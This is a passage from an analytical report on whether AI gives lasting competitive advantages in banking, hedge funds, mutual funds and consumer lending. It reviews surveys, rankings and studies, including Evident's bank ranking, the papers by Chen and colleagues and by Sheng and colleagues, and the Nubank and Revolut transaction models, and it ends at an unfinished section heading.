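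Patents are an imperfect measure of AI use, because a bank can use AI heavily without patenting any of it. A small bank that rents all its AI will never appear in the data. The period studied also ends two years before the release of ChatGPT, when banks had far fewer language models to rent.

AI research is similarly concentrated. FF News' *Two-Thirds of Banking Sector AI Research Driven by Five Banks* (2026) reports an Evident analysis of more than 2,700 AI papers from 50 large banks. JPMorgan, Capital One, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), Wells Fargo and TD Bank produced 65% of the latest year's output. But the number of banks publishing AI research has risen from 25 to 46 since 2019. Papers are a weak barrier to competition because rivals can read them, but they are better evidence of which banks can attract researchers.

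### The Evident ranking

Evident also ranks 50 of the world's largest banks each year on how advanced they are in AI. In the October 2026 edition, JPMorgan came first, Capital One second and RBC third (Evident, 2026). The trade newspaper American Banker covered the result under the headline *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens* (Crosman, 2026). Euronews' *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10* (2026) reported that JPMorgan had widened its lead and North American banks had "tightened their grip".

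Evident's own summary is more mixed, calling the top three "undisputed" but adding that "behind the top leaders, the race is tightening." A year earlier, JPMorgan's lead over Capital One had halved, according to Banking Exchange's *JPMorganChase Named Leading Bank for AI Innovation*. The lead grew the next year, so there is little evidence of a trend.

Evident bases its ranking on public information and scores each bank on more than 70 indicators in four groups. Talent counts for 45% of the total and innovation, which includes research, patents and ventures, for 30%. Leadership, meaning how the bank and its executives present AI in public, counts for 15%, and openness about responsible AI for 10%.

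Capital One, second overall, ranks first in both talent and innovation, and JPMorgan ranks second in both. JPMorgan is first overall because it leads the other two groups, where Capital One ranks 40th and 18th. Capital One fell 20 places on leadership in 2026, which probably explains much of why JPMorgan's lead widened. Much of the reported gap between the two banks therefore comes from how well each one talks about AI.

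Evident's ranking includes no small banks, so it can't show whether they are falling behind. Even the lowest-ranked American bank, First Citizens, has more than $200 billion of assets. Among the American regional banks in the ranking, U.S. Bank rose seven places, PNC five, Truist two and First Citizens one, while Citizens Financial stayed where it was. Larger banks don't always rank higher. RBC and Commonwealth Bank of Australia are third and fourth, well ahead of the much larger HSBC.

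Evidence of financial returns is thinner. In the 2025 edition, only BNP Paribas, DBS and JPMorgan reported both actual and expected returns from AI, according to DIGIT. By the second quarter of 2026, 16 banks had put a figure on AI's group-wide value, though Evident noted less proof for individual uses.

RBC, which aims to get between $700 million and $1 billion (Canadian) of value from AI by 2027, gives some idea of what such figures contain. In its press release on the ranking, RBC (2026) reported that its analysts now cover more than 17.5 companies each on average, up from 14.5 in 2024, with the help of an AI tool that drafts research reports. That is about 21% more companies per analyst, but clients may not pay 21% more for the research. RBC also said that machine learning let it offer about 40% more credit limit increases to people with under two years of credit history, worth nearly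 $300 million in extra credit. The release doesn't include a default rate for those customers, so it is impossible to tell whether the lending was profitable.

### Fintechs and incumbents in the Cambridge survey

The Cambridge survey of AI use covers much smaller firms. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions responded. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls a firm "advanced" if the firm is scaling AI up or using it to transform the business.

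| Answer | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI | 47% | 30% |
| Using AI to transform the business | 19% | 6% |
| Uses AI agents | 57% | 45% |
| Uses generative AI | 69% | 75% |
| Spends under $10,000 a year on AI | 45% | 25% |
| Spends over $1 million a year on AI | 11% | 31% |
| Reports higher profit from AI | 56% | 34% |

The fintechs spent less and reported more progress, possibly because they had less to fix first. Among traditional institutions, 49% named data quality or availability as an obstacle, compared with 34% of fintechs. Traditional institutions were also more likely to keep their systems on their own premises. They were ahead of fintechs in older techniques such as time-series forecasting, which banks have used for decades.

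These results come from firms that chose to take part and rated themselves, so a ten-person payments company whose staff all use a chatbot may call its business transformed, while a bank with 50,000 employees and several hundred AI projects may not. The spending figures come from only 234 of the 352 firms. Only 56 of the 352 operate in North America, so the survey is a weak guide to American banking.

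The comparison also doesn't separate large firms from small ones. A fintech is usually small, but it has little in common with a community bank that runs on a rented core system. In the Cambridge data, 57% of firms with 50 or more employees used AI agents, compared with 47% of smaller firms. Of the firms with fewer than 50 employees that reported the size of their AI teams, 38% had a single person working on AI.

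### Did adopting generative AI cut bank profits?

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026), a working paper on American banks, found that adopting generative AI cut return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the owners' capital, by 4.28 percentage points. The drop was 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones. If this were right, it would strongly support the view that AI favors larger firms.

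The method is synthetic difference-in-differences. Ordinary difference-in-differences compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group. Suppose return on equity fell from 12% to 10% at banks that adopted AI and rose from 9% to 10% at other banks. The adopters lost two percentage points and the other banks gained one, so the estimated effect of adoption is minus three points.

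Comparing AI adopters with non-adopters over time works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which is doubtful when one contains JPMorgan and the other a small savings bank. The synthetic version of this comparison gives more weight to the non-adopters whose past results, taken together, best track the adopters' results, and to the earlier quarters that are most useful for the comparison. The weighted results are used to estimate what the adopters would have earned without AI.

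The paper starts with 809 bank holding companies but uses few of them in its estimate. The ranges below come from the margins of error Kikuchi reports.

| Group | Adopters | Comparison banks | Estimated change in return on equity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 36 | −4.3 points | −6.0 to −2.5 |
| Larger | 4 | 8 | −1.3 points | −2.3 to −0.3 |
| Smaller | 6 | 28 | −5.2 points | −8.6 to −1.8 |

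The difference between large and small banks therefore comes from comparing only four large adopters with six smaller ones. The two groups' ranges overlap, and very bad results at two of the smaller adopters could account for most of the gap.

The paper also defines small banks inconsistently. In the abstract they are the bottom quarter by assets, but in the tables they are the bottom three-quarters. Under the second definition, a "small" bank could have up to about $18 billion in assets, far more than a typical community bank.

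The measure of adoption is worse. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter from the first quarter in which its securities filings contain any term from a list that includes "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation", "Claude" and "Gemini". A bank that warned investors about criminals using ChatGPT could count as an adopter, and so could one with an executive named Claude. However, Kikuchi reports similar results after leaving out standard risk warnings.

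The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Average return on equity in the data is 10.8%, so a fall of 4.3 points would cut a typical bank's profit by about 40%. JPMorgan made $57 billion in 2025, according to The Asian Banker, and its reported $2 billion of AI spending is about 3.5% of that. For AI spending to explain the fall, a bank that had just started to mention AI in its filings would need to spend a far larger share of its profit than JPMorgan does.

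The regional banking crisis seems a likelier cause. Kikuchi dates the arrival of generative AI to the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and other regional banks had to pay more to keep their depositors. If the ten adopters were more exposed to this than the comparison banks, the resulting difference would look like an effect of AI. Kikuchi found no effect after moving the start date to 2020, but that check can't detect a problem specific to 2023.

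The paper's quarter-by-quarter chart also contradicts its headline result. The gap between adopters and their comparison group should be close to zero before adoption, but adopters were already falling behind, by 3.1 points of return on equity in the last quarter before they first mentioned AI. Their results improved afterward. Kikuchi attributes the earlier fall to spending on preparation and describes the pattern as a J-curve, in which a firm pays for a new technology first and benefits later. But if the costs came before the first mention, the paper uses the wrong adoption date and its main estimate compares the wrong quarters.

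The paper also shows smaller signs of carelessness. For example, it lists 24,270 observations for some regressions, but the data contain only 13,777 figures for return on equity. The paper should carry almost no weight on whether AI hurts small banks more than large ones. Its explanation, that large banks can spread the cost of adoption more widely, is reasonable, but the paper adds almost no support for it.

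### Do cheap tools make size matter less?

The opposing view is that rented models have removed much of the cost that used to hold small banks back. In a review of earlier banking research, Kikuchi cites Frame and colleagues (2014), who found that small budgets and a lack of expertise put community banks at a disadvantage in adopting technology, and Jagtiani and Lemieux (2018), who suggested that partnerships with fintechs might let them skip ahead. Fuster and colleagues (2019) found that fintech mortgage lenders processed applications 20% faster than traditional lenders with no increase in defaults. That study measured outcomes, but it predates generative AI, and the firms that benefited were new lenders rather than small banks.

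The Cambridge survey supports the argument's first step, that small budgets now buy access to good AI. In the survey, 58% of fintechs and 61% of traditional institutions use foundation models, even though more than 70% of the fintechs spend less than $100,000 a year on AI.

The survey's results on profits are less encouraging. Of the firms that spent more than $100,000 a year, 62% reported that AI had raised their profits, compared with 39% of those that spent less. Firms using specialist methods such as reinforcement learning, which tend to be expensive, were also more likely to report a gain than firms using generative AI, 49% of which did. More profitable firms can afford to spend more, so this doesn't show that the spending caused the profits, but it does suggest that cheap access to AI may not be enough to close the gap.

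Industry-wide figures don't settle the matter either. Community banks had a wider interest margin than the industry as a whole in early 2026, but they also did before generative AI, partly because they make different kinds of loans. Their share of US banking had been shrinking for decades before ChatGPT. No convincing study has yet separated AI's effect on profits, loan losses or market share from these older patterns.

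Cheap AI may even help the largest banks by drawing attention to them in chatbot answers. *JPMorgan owns AI answers. Here's how rivals can compete* (Crosman, 2026) reported on a study of consumer-banking questions put to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. JPMorgan had nearly a third of the models' "mindshare", roughly its share of the attention given to banks in their answers. On small-business banking, however, chatbots favored the fintech Mercury, so the effect depends on the question. Renting a good fraud model from a supplier does not make a community bank any more likely to appear in a chatbot's answer.

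## AI-driven hedge funds and their returns

Bank profits depend on interest rates, loan losses and much else, so any effect of AI is hard to isolate. Hedge funds, the lightly regulated private funds that trade for wealthy people and institutions, are a simpler test. They have no branches or cheap deposits to rely on and compete for investors on their returns, so if AI gives some funds a lasting advantage, it should show up in those returns.

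### Why a trading edge fades

Suppose a fund learns to use the wording of companies' announcements to spot shares that are about to rise from $100 to $105. It buys at $100 and makes $5 a share. When a second fund learns the same method, the two compete for the same shares and push the price to $102 before either has finished buying. Once ten funds know the method, the price jumps to nearly $105 at once and they earn almost nothing from it. The gain goes to the people selling the shares, who now get a fair price.

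However, the edge cannot disappear completely, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Gathering and interpreting information costs money. If prices already reflected all information, investors could not recover that cost and would stop paying it, so prices would stop reflecting the information. The market settles where an informed investor's extra trading profit just covers the cost of being informed.

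Suppose mispriced shares are worth $100 million a year to the funds that find them, the funds share this equally, and finding them costs each fund $10 million. The market can then support ten such funds. If AI cuts the cost to $1 million, the market can support a hundred, each collecting $1 million. In practice the number would be lower, because the mispricing shrinks as more funds trade on it. In both cases the last fund to enter makes no profit after costs. Only a fund with lower costs than that last entrant, or with information that others cannot buy, makes a profit.

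### The vanishing lead of AI hedge funds

The best long-run evidence comes from Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*. They used a language model to sort more than 116,000 disclosures that investment advisers filed with the US securities regulator, and matched them to job advertisements. To measure returns, they classified 7,896 US hedge funds by their strategy descriptions, counting a fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned using AI techniques to make predictions and trading signals. Funds that used AI only for research support or office work did not count.

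Before 2017, the AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points a month, or roughly 6% a year. Chen and colleagues could not distinguish the lead in later years from zero. The findings are consistent with the monthly lead shrinking by about 6 basis points a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary by NBER, which circulated the paper.

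At that rate of 6 points a year, a 50-point lead lasts a little over eight years. The 50 points are an average for 2005 to 2016. If the lead stood at 50 points in the middle of that period, around the start of 2011, it would still have been 14 points at the start of 2017 and would have run out in 2019. Hedge fund returns are so erratic that a 14-point lead is hard to detect, so the evidence fits a slow fade as well as a sudden end.

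Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their lead. This counts against the data feedback loop, in which an early start brings more data and then better predictions. The result is perhaps unsurprising, since most AI-driven funds trade liquid instruments across many markets, where a fund learns little from its own trades that a rival could not learn from public prices.

Chen and colleagues also compared AI-driven funds with "sibling" funds that the same adviser ran without AI. The AI funds beat their siblings by about 35 basis points a month. Belonging to a better firm can't explain this gap, because both funds had the same owner, reputation and back office, but advisers may have given their AI funds the best staff.

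The returns of AI funds moved together less than those of other funds. The average correlation between two AI funds was 0.021, against 0.124 for other funds in the same strategy category, where 1 means that two funds always rise and fall in step. But the August 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* reported that AI funds moved together more. Because the result reversed between drafts, it deserves little weight, though it matters for whether shared models could destabilize markets.

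If the newer figure is right, crowding into the same trades did not cause the AI funds' lead to fade. More likely, funds without the AI label adopted similar methods, which would have raised the comparison group's returns.

These funds are also small. They held about $12 billion in 2024, and in 2023 they made up 2.7% of the hedge funds studied. Their share of US hedge fund assets rose from about 0.3–0.6% between 2014 and 2020 to 1.2–1.4% from 2022, after their lead in returns had largely disappeared.

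### ChatGPT in hedge funds' trades

Generative AI arrived after the older AI funds had lost their lead, and using it takes far less specialist skill. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined funds' trades for signs that they used it.

Large US investment managers must report their shareholdings every quarter. Sheng and colleagues gave ChatGPT the transcripts of companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, and asked it 14 questions about each company, such as how the company expected its revenue to change over the next quarter. ChatGPT scored each answer from −1 to 1. They then tried to explain each fund's purchases and sales, first using five ordinary facts about each company, including its size and recent share performance, and then adding the 14 scores.

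A fund's "GenAI Reliance" is the additional share of the variation in its trades that is explained when the scores are added to the ordinary facts. If the ordinary facts explain 15% and the scores raise this to 41%, the fund's reliance is 0.26, which was the average. A statistical test of whether the improvement was larger than chance would produce suggests that 21% of hedge funds had adopted generative AI by the end of 2022, and close to 60% by 2024.

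Sheng and colleagues compared the returns of 644 hedge fund companies between 2016 and September 2024, using a difference-in-differences design. Before mid-2022, funds that relied heavily on AI did no better than the rest. Afterwards, a fund at the 75th percentile of reliance earned an abnormal return (the return beyond what its risks would normally earn) 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points higher per quarter than a fund at the 25th percentile, depending on the adjustment for risk. That is 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points a year, which they round to 2–4%.

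The return is also calculated from the US shares that each company reported at the end of the quarter. It leaves out bets against shares, trades within the quarter and fees, so clients may have received less.

Other managers, such as mutual fund companies, also used generative AI more over time but did not clearly benefit. Their raw returns fell as they relied on it more, although one risk-adjusted measure showed a weak improvement. Sheng and colleagues point to mutual funds' narrower mandates and closer supervision. They also found much larger gains at hedge funds that had advertised for AI specialists before ChatGPT's release.

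In the May 2025 draft of their paper, Sheng and colleagues reported in the abstract that small and young hedge funds did not gain, and suggested that generative AI may widen existing gaps between investors. By August, they had removed the finding from the abstract and moved the detailed results to an appendix, but the text still reports that large, old and active funds gained and that small, young and passive ones did not. The study uses quarterly reports that only firms with substantial US shareholdings have to file, so it does not cover the smallest hedge funds, which have the most to gain from using AI as a cheap analyst.

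### Doubts about the measure

An earlier draft used ChatGPT's outages as evidence that the tool caused the higher returns. If ChatGPT helps funds, it should help them less when it is down. The gain was 64% smaller in quarters with many outages, and up to 80% smaller on other measures of return.

That effect is too large for outages to plausibly explain. OpenAI's website listed 42 outages between the start of 2023 and March 2024, and only 13 lasted more than an hour. Losing a few hours could not plausibly wipe out most of a quarter's benefit. Only two quarters counted as having many outages, so anything else unusual about those quarters could have produced the same result. By August 2025, Sheng and colleagues described the outage results as "weak evidence", and about 80% of the funds they surveyed had not noticed an impact. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes separate research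 by Lin Pengkai, who found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. That is good evidence that investors use ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that using it raises their returns.

The finance professor Amit Goyal discussed the paper at a conference in May 2025, in slides also titled *Generative AI and Asset Management*. Goyal (2025) pointed out that adding 14 scores can only raise the share of trades explained, so every fund appears to rely on ChatGPT to some degree, even in 2016. The measure also ignored direction, so a fund that sold whatever ChatGPT favored would count as a heavy user.

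Because of the first problem, the average reliance of 0.26 could be mostly noise from funds with few holdings. Fourteen columns of random numbers would "explain" about 29% of the trades of a fund that traded 50 stocks (14 ÷ 49), and about 3% for a fund that traded 500. Goyal's slides treat the average as 0.26%, which makes it look too small to matter. Funds that hold few stocks will tend to score high every year. If they did well after mid-2022, when a handful of large technology companies led the market, their gains would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

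Sheng and colleagues have partial answers. They got similar results after replacing the score with a yes-or-no label for early adopters, based on the test that allows for chance. However, that label uses trades from the first half of 2022, months before ChatGPT's public release, when funds could use the underlying model only through a developer service. On direction, they also compared individual trades. Those that agreed with ChatGPT's scores earned 2.57% a quarter, and those that disagreed earned 0.35%.

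*Generative AI and Asset Management* also includes a survey of hedge funds, and the 33 respondents from its sample reported adoption dates close to the paper's estimates. The *Review of Financial Studies* has since published the paper, according to the Ivy College of Business's page on it. Goyal believed the central result despite his criticisms. Hedge funds more likely than not gained in 2022–2024, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

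### Mutual funds

Mutual funds, which sell to the general public, seem to have gained from an older kind of AI. In *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?*, Yiming Zhang (2024) measured adoption by the proportion of AI specialists each fund company had hired, estimated from job advertisements, which averaged about 2%. Between 2017 and 2022, the fifth of funds with the highest proportion beat the fifth with the lowest by 2.89% a year. The gain came from picking shares rather than timing the market, and mostly from large, old companies that have a lot written about them.

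A company that can hire machine-learning specialists may also be better at hiring everyone else. Zhang adjusted for hiring quality, but the measure covers a whole company, so it cannot show whether a particular fund used the specialists' work.

Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, looked at portfolios instead. They trained a neural network to predict share returns from public information, including 697 million news articles, and checked which US mutual funds held more of the shares it favored. From 2002 to 2022, the 10% of funds whose holdings best matched the network's predictions outperformed the 10% with the worst match by 2.4% to 3.0% a year. When they added hiring to the same analysis, hiring no longer predicted returns.

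However, a good stock-picker who has never used a computer would also tend to hold shares that a good model would select. The funds that matched the model best traded less than others, although machine-learning strategies usually require a lot of trading. Many of these funds may have picked stocks well without using machine learning.

Hu and colleagues also found that smaller funds followed the model better, probably because their trades move prices less. This is the reverse of the finding for ChatGPT and hedge funds. Larger funds can more easily pay for specialists and data, but they have more trouble trading on what they find.

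### Putting the studies together

| Study | Funds | What counts as AI | Years | Lead per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hedge funds | The fund's description names AI trading techniques | Before 2017 | About 6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hedge funds | The same | 2017–2024 | None detectable |
| Zhang | Mutual funds | AI specialists hired by the company | 2017–2022 | 2.9%, top fifth over bottom fifth |
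| Hu and colleagues | Mutual funds | Holdings match a machine-learning model | 2002–2022 | 2.4–3.0%, top tenth over bottom tenth |
| Sheng and colleagues | Hedge funds | ChatGPT's scores help explain trades | Mid-2022 to 2024 | 2–4%, 75th percentile over 25th |
| Sheng and colleagues | Other managers | The same | Mid-2022 to 2024 | No clear gain |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define adoption very differently. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and similar investors, surveyed 150 managers in the first half of 2025 and found that 95% used generative AI in their work (Pai, 2025, *Hedge funds accelerate Gen AI adoption as investor scrutiny rises, AIMA finds*). Using it to draft an email would probably count. Sheng and colleagues count only funds whose trades show signs of AI use, and put adoption at around 60%. Less than 3% of funds meet Chen and colleagues'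 definition, which requires a fund to mention AI in its own description.

Under the strictest definition of an AI fund, many of the "non-AI" funds in Chen and colleagues' comparison were probably using AI too. Sheng and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which more than half of hedge fund managers already used AI or machine learning in their strategies. The vanishing lead may therefore be partly due to AI spreading to the comparison group. Whatever the cause, a client no longer gains that lead by choosing an AI fund.

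The type of AI also differs. The older AI funds mostly predicted prices in liquid markets, where many well-equipped rivals were doing the same. ChatGPT was new, and it helped funds read what individual companies said. Mutual funds compete mainly with other mutual funds, few of which had hired many AI specialists by 2022, so an advantage could last longer among them.

The generative AI lead already shows signs of shrinking. Using data up to mid-2023, Sheng and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.70 to 1.15 percentage points a quarter. With five more quarters of data, the estimate fell to 0.45 to 0.87 points. If every quarter counted equally, the gain in those five later quarters would have averaged about 0.45 points a quarter, half the earlier figure. This calculation is rough because the sample also changed slightly between drafts.

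The behavior of share dealers supports the same conclusion. Dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear that a customer knows more than they do. In 2022 the gap was wider for shares that ChatGPT-reliant funds traded heavily, especially on days when companies announced earnings. By 2024, when most funds used such tools, this difference had disappeared.

### High-Flyer and the value of owning chips

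Few funds can afford thousands of AI chips, so computing power might be a more durable advantage than access to ChatGPT, which anyone can rent. The Chinese fund manager High-Flyer is the best-known test of this idea. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2015, built its trading around neural networks and started buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*). In 2023 he used the fund's resources to start the AI company DeepSeek.

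High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, and the firm managed more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion), according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China's quant hedge funds outperform* (2026). Its assets nearly matched those of all the AI-driven funds in Chen and colleagues' US data. But its return was second to Ningbo Lingjun's 70% among large Chinese managers that trade by computer model, and the whole group did well that year. Such managers beat their benchmarks by an average of 16.75% in 2025 and 3.11% in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on whether these funds caused the July crash.

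In July 2026 all nine High-Flyer products with published results fell by more than 20%, and eight were down for the year, as 李 (2026) reported in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%！*. Most of the July decline came from the wider market, since an index of smaller Chinese companies fell by nearly 20% that month. But several rivals did better, including Yanfu, where only one of 14 products was down for the year. Managers blamed crowded trades and a jump in the volatility of momentum strategies, which buy recent winners.

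Funds that try to beat the CSI 500 share index beat it by only 0.85 points in the first seven months of 2026, compared with an average of 8.9 over the previous eight years, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026). Channelchek's *DeepSeek's Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund* reports that Chinese quantitative funds broadly recovered by August. A fund that loses 20% needs a 25% gain to recover, which would be unusual in a single month.

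High-Flyer's computing budget was very large for a fund manager, but it did not put the firm consistently ahead of its rivals or protect it from a crowded market. The chips may still have helped its trading, but nobody outside the firm knows how it would have done without them.

The chips turned out to be worth more outside trading. By August 2026 DeepSeek was seeking new money at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026). It had already raised about 51 billion yuan in its first outside round, including about 20 billion from Liang. The hedge fund High-Flyer could no longer have paid for this alone. Keeping a fifth of a 56.6% gain on 70 billion yuan would have earned it about 8 billion, less than a sixth of what DeepSeek raised.

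### What the free release changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best foreign ones, and let anyone download its weights. Any fund could now run a model that High-Flyer's profits had helped to build. If High-Flyer had an advantage in reading company reports and news, it lost much of it once competitors could use the same model.

DeepSeek published language models, but High-Flyer did not release its trading signals, cleaned price data or methods for buying without moving the market. High-Flyer had excellent returns in 2025, after the release, which suggests that most of its edge lay in what it kept private, or that a rising market hid any loss of that edge. Results were weaker in 2026, when every fund could use models like R1, but the managers attributed them to crowded momentum trades, which would explain the decline even without DeepSeek's release.

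Free model weights also don't help a fund that wants to train its own models on decades of price records, which still takes chips. Some trading firms are spending heavily on these. XTX Markets, a London firm that trades by algorithm, announced in 2025 that it would invest more than €1 billion in data centers in Finland. Spread over five years, €1 billion would be €200 million a year, or 2% of the assets of a €10 billion fund and 40% of the assets of a €500 million one.

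By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, a cost that few firms can afford should support a higher reward than one that everyone can afford, so an edge from compute should fade more slowly than an edge from ChatGPT. It could still fade if several firms of XTX's size build similar data centers, find similar patterns and compete the profits away. In that case, the companies that sell the chips would be the most certain to profit.

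## Lending and fraud models built on payment records

Trading funds lose their edge because rivals can learn from the same prices. A lender's records of its customers' payments are harder to match, since no market or website publishes them. Their value depends on how much better they predict than information any lender can buy. In consumer credit, that information is mainly a credit bureau score.

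### Ant Group's loans without collateral

Banks often ask small firms for collateral, usually property, because they can't tell which firms will repay. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, relies on data instead. *Data vs collateral* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared loans from Ant's MYbank with ordinary bank loans, using a random sample of more than 2 million firms between January 2017 and April 2019.

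When house prices in a firm's city rose by 1%, the firm's secured bank credit rose by about 0.59% and its unsecured bank credit by about 0.21%. MYbank's lending showed no clear link to house prices, but followed the firm's sales and its "network score", which measures how central the firm is among Alipay's users.

Data did take the place of collateral in MYbank's decisions, but this does not show that the data predicted repayment. MYbank calculates its credit ratings from sales and network scores, so its lending would follow those measures even if they predicted nothing. The comparison measures what each lender responded to, not whose borrowers repaid more often. Two of the five researchers worked for Ant.

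*How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (2019) tested the predictions of credit scoring models on transaction data from a Chinese fintech lender. A model that combined machine learning with non-traditional data predicted better than the kind of model banks typically use. The data cover only May to September 2017, but a regulatory change in that period worsened credit conditions, which made the test harder.

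Ant also has a way to collect its money. If a shop sells through Alibaba's online marketplace, Ant can deduct repayments from the shop's revenue or threaten to exclude the shop from the platform. A bank couldn't do this even if it bought all of Ant's data.

Ant probably took little business from banks at the time. The median MYbank borrower owed 6,900 yuan (about $975), compared with 60,000 yuan for an unsecured bank loan, and most of the borrowers had no bank loan.

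### Website traces against credit bureau scores

The best comparison of free, bought and private information is *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), which covers 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a short loan.

For each customer, the researchers had a credit bureau score and ten traces that any website can record, including the type of device, the time of day, the email provider, and whether the customer made a typing error in the email address. The gap in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as the gap between customers with a median bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. Customers with their own name in their email address were 30% less likely to default.

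Berg and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen customer who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect model 100%. The table adds two earlier studies of German bank loans that Berg and colleagues cite, in which the lenders also had their own records of the borrower's accounts, income and credit history.

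| Borrowers | Bureau score alone | With extra information | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | 68.3% | 73.6% | Ten website traces |
| One large German bank | 66.6% | 75.4% | The bank's own records |
| 296 German savings banks | 66.5% | 78.4% | The banks' own records |

The traces alone scored 69.6%, slightly better than the bureau score. The correlation between the two was only about 10%, so combining them worked much better than using either one.

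Private records therefore outperform the data any lender can buy by 9 to 12 points in these two samples. The free traces that any lender with a website can collect added 5 points, roughly half as much. Subtracting one gain from the other would be wrong, because the borrowers differ and the traces may partly repeat what a bank already knows. But a bank's lead over an outside lender is probably smaller than its lead over the bureau score.

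Xin Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, questioned whether the result carries over to long-term loans. That seems a fair concern, since a customer who forgets a furniture bill may still pay a mortgage for 25 years. Berg and colleagues partly address it by showing that the traces also predicted later changes in customers' bureau scores. Customers may also learn to cheat. They could type more carefully at no cost, though buying an iPhone to look creditworthy would be expensive.

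### How a payment history becomes model input

Most lenders still turn payments into summary figures, such as average monthly spending, and feed these to a model built from many small decision trees. The order of payments and most of the text are lost. The newer method borrows from language models. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses it to make credit decisions for more than 100 million customers. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, describe how Nubank's model, nuFormer, works:

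1. The system turns each payment into a short string of tokens. One token records whether money came in or went out, one records which of 21 size bands the amount falls in, and three give the month, day and weekday. The description, such as a shop's name, becomes a few word pieces. A payment takes about 14 tokens on average, compared with about 55 if written out as text. The model can take in 2,048 tokens at once, so it can cover roughly 146 payments instead of 37.
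2. The system strings a customer's payments together in date order, and the model learns to predict the next token. This step needs no record of who repaid.
3. Nubank trains the model again on customers whose later behavior it knows, and adds 291 other facts, including bureau scores. The output is the chance that the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

Nubank trained the final version on 203 million examples and tested it on 2 million from a different period. The new model's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of the tree-based model Nubank had been using. The paper doesn't give the AUC itself, but an increase of that size would raise an AUC of 75% to 75.9%.

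The 1.25% gain is much smaller than the gains in the German studies, but Nubank's old model already used private payment records in summary form. The gain comes from processing the same records better, and Braithwaite and colleagues put it at three times that of a typical successful upgrade. They also report a 32% rise in a "long-term surrogate metric" after launch, but they don't define the metric, so that number is hard to use.

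### Revolut's model

Revolut, a British fintech, built a model called PRAGMA from 24 billion events in the records of 26 million users in 111 countries. The events include taps in the app, share trades and messages as well as payments (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, *PRAGMA*, 2026). PRAGMA represents each event as a set of labelled values with a time attached, and groups amounts into bands based on how common they are.

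The training program hides some individual values, whole events and types of field, and PRAGMA learns to reconstruct them from the rest. Revolut can then adapt the model to a new task by adjusting only 2–4% of its parameters.

Ostroukhov and colleagues published only relative results because Revolut considers the actual scores commercially sensitive. The third column below compares the largest version of PRAGMA, which has 1 billion parameters, with the model Revolut previously used or built for each task. The last column shows how much the first, gap-filling stage of training helped, by comparing a medium-sized PRAGMA with an identical model that skipped that stage and learned only from the examples for the task.

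| Task | Measure | Gain over the earlier model | Gain from the gap-filling stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | AUC | +12.4% | +1.6% |
| Credit scoring | Precision-recall AUC, which rewards picking out rare defaulters | +130.2% | +13.0% |
| Fraud | Share of alarms that were right | +16.7% | +8.0% |
| Fraud | Share of fraud caught | +64.7% | +17.0% |
| Spotting subscriptions | F1 score | +5.6% | +0.6% |
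| Predicting which customers will be profitable | AUC | +2.6% | +0.3% |
| Money laundering | F0.5 score, which penalizes false alarms more than missed cases | −47.1% | Not reported |

Precision-recall scores start low when defaults are rare, so Revolut's 130% gain could be a rise from only 0.10 to 0.23. Its 12.4% rise in ordinary AUC is harder to explain, because it is ten times Nubank's. If Revolut's old model had scored 75%, the new one would score 84%. Better use of similar records would be unlikely to help one bank ten times as much as the other, so the most likely explanation is that Revolut's old model was weaker than Nubank's. Nubank's figure is the safer guide because Nubank describes its old model in detail and Revolut does not.

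PRAGMA was worse than Revolut's existing system at detecting money laundering. Criminals move money through chains of accounts, and PRAGMA processes each customer's history separately, so it misses the links between accounts that the existing system uses. This test used a simpler method of adapting PRAGMA than most of the other tests did, which may have exaggerated the gap.

### How much more data helps

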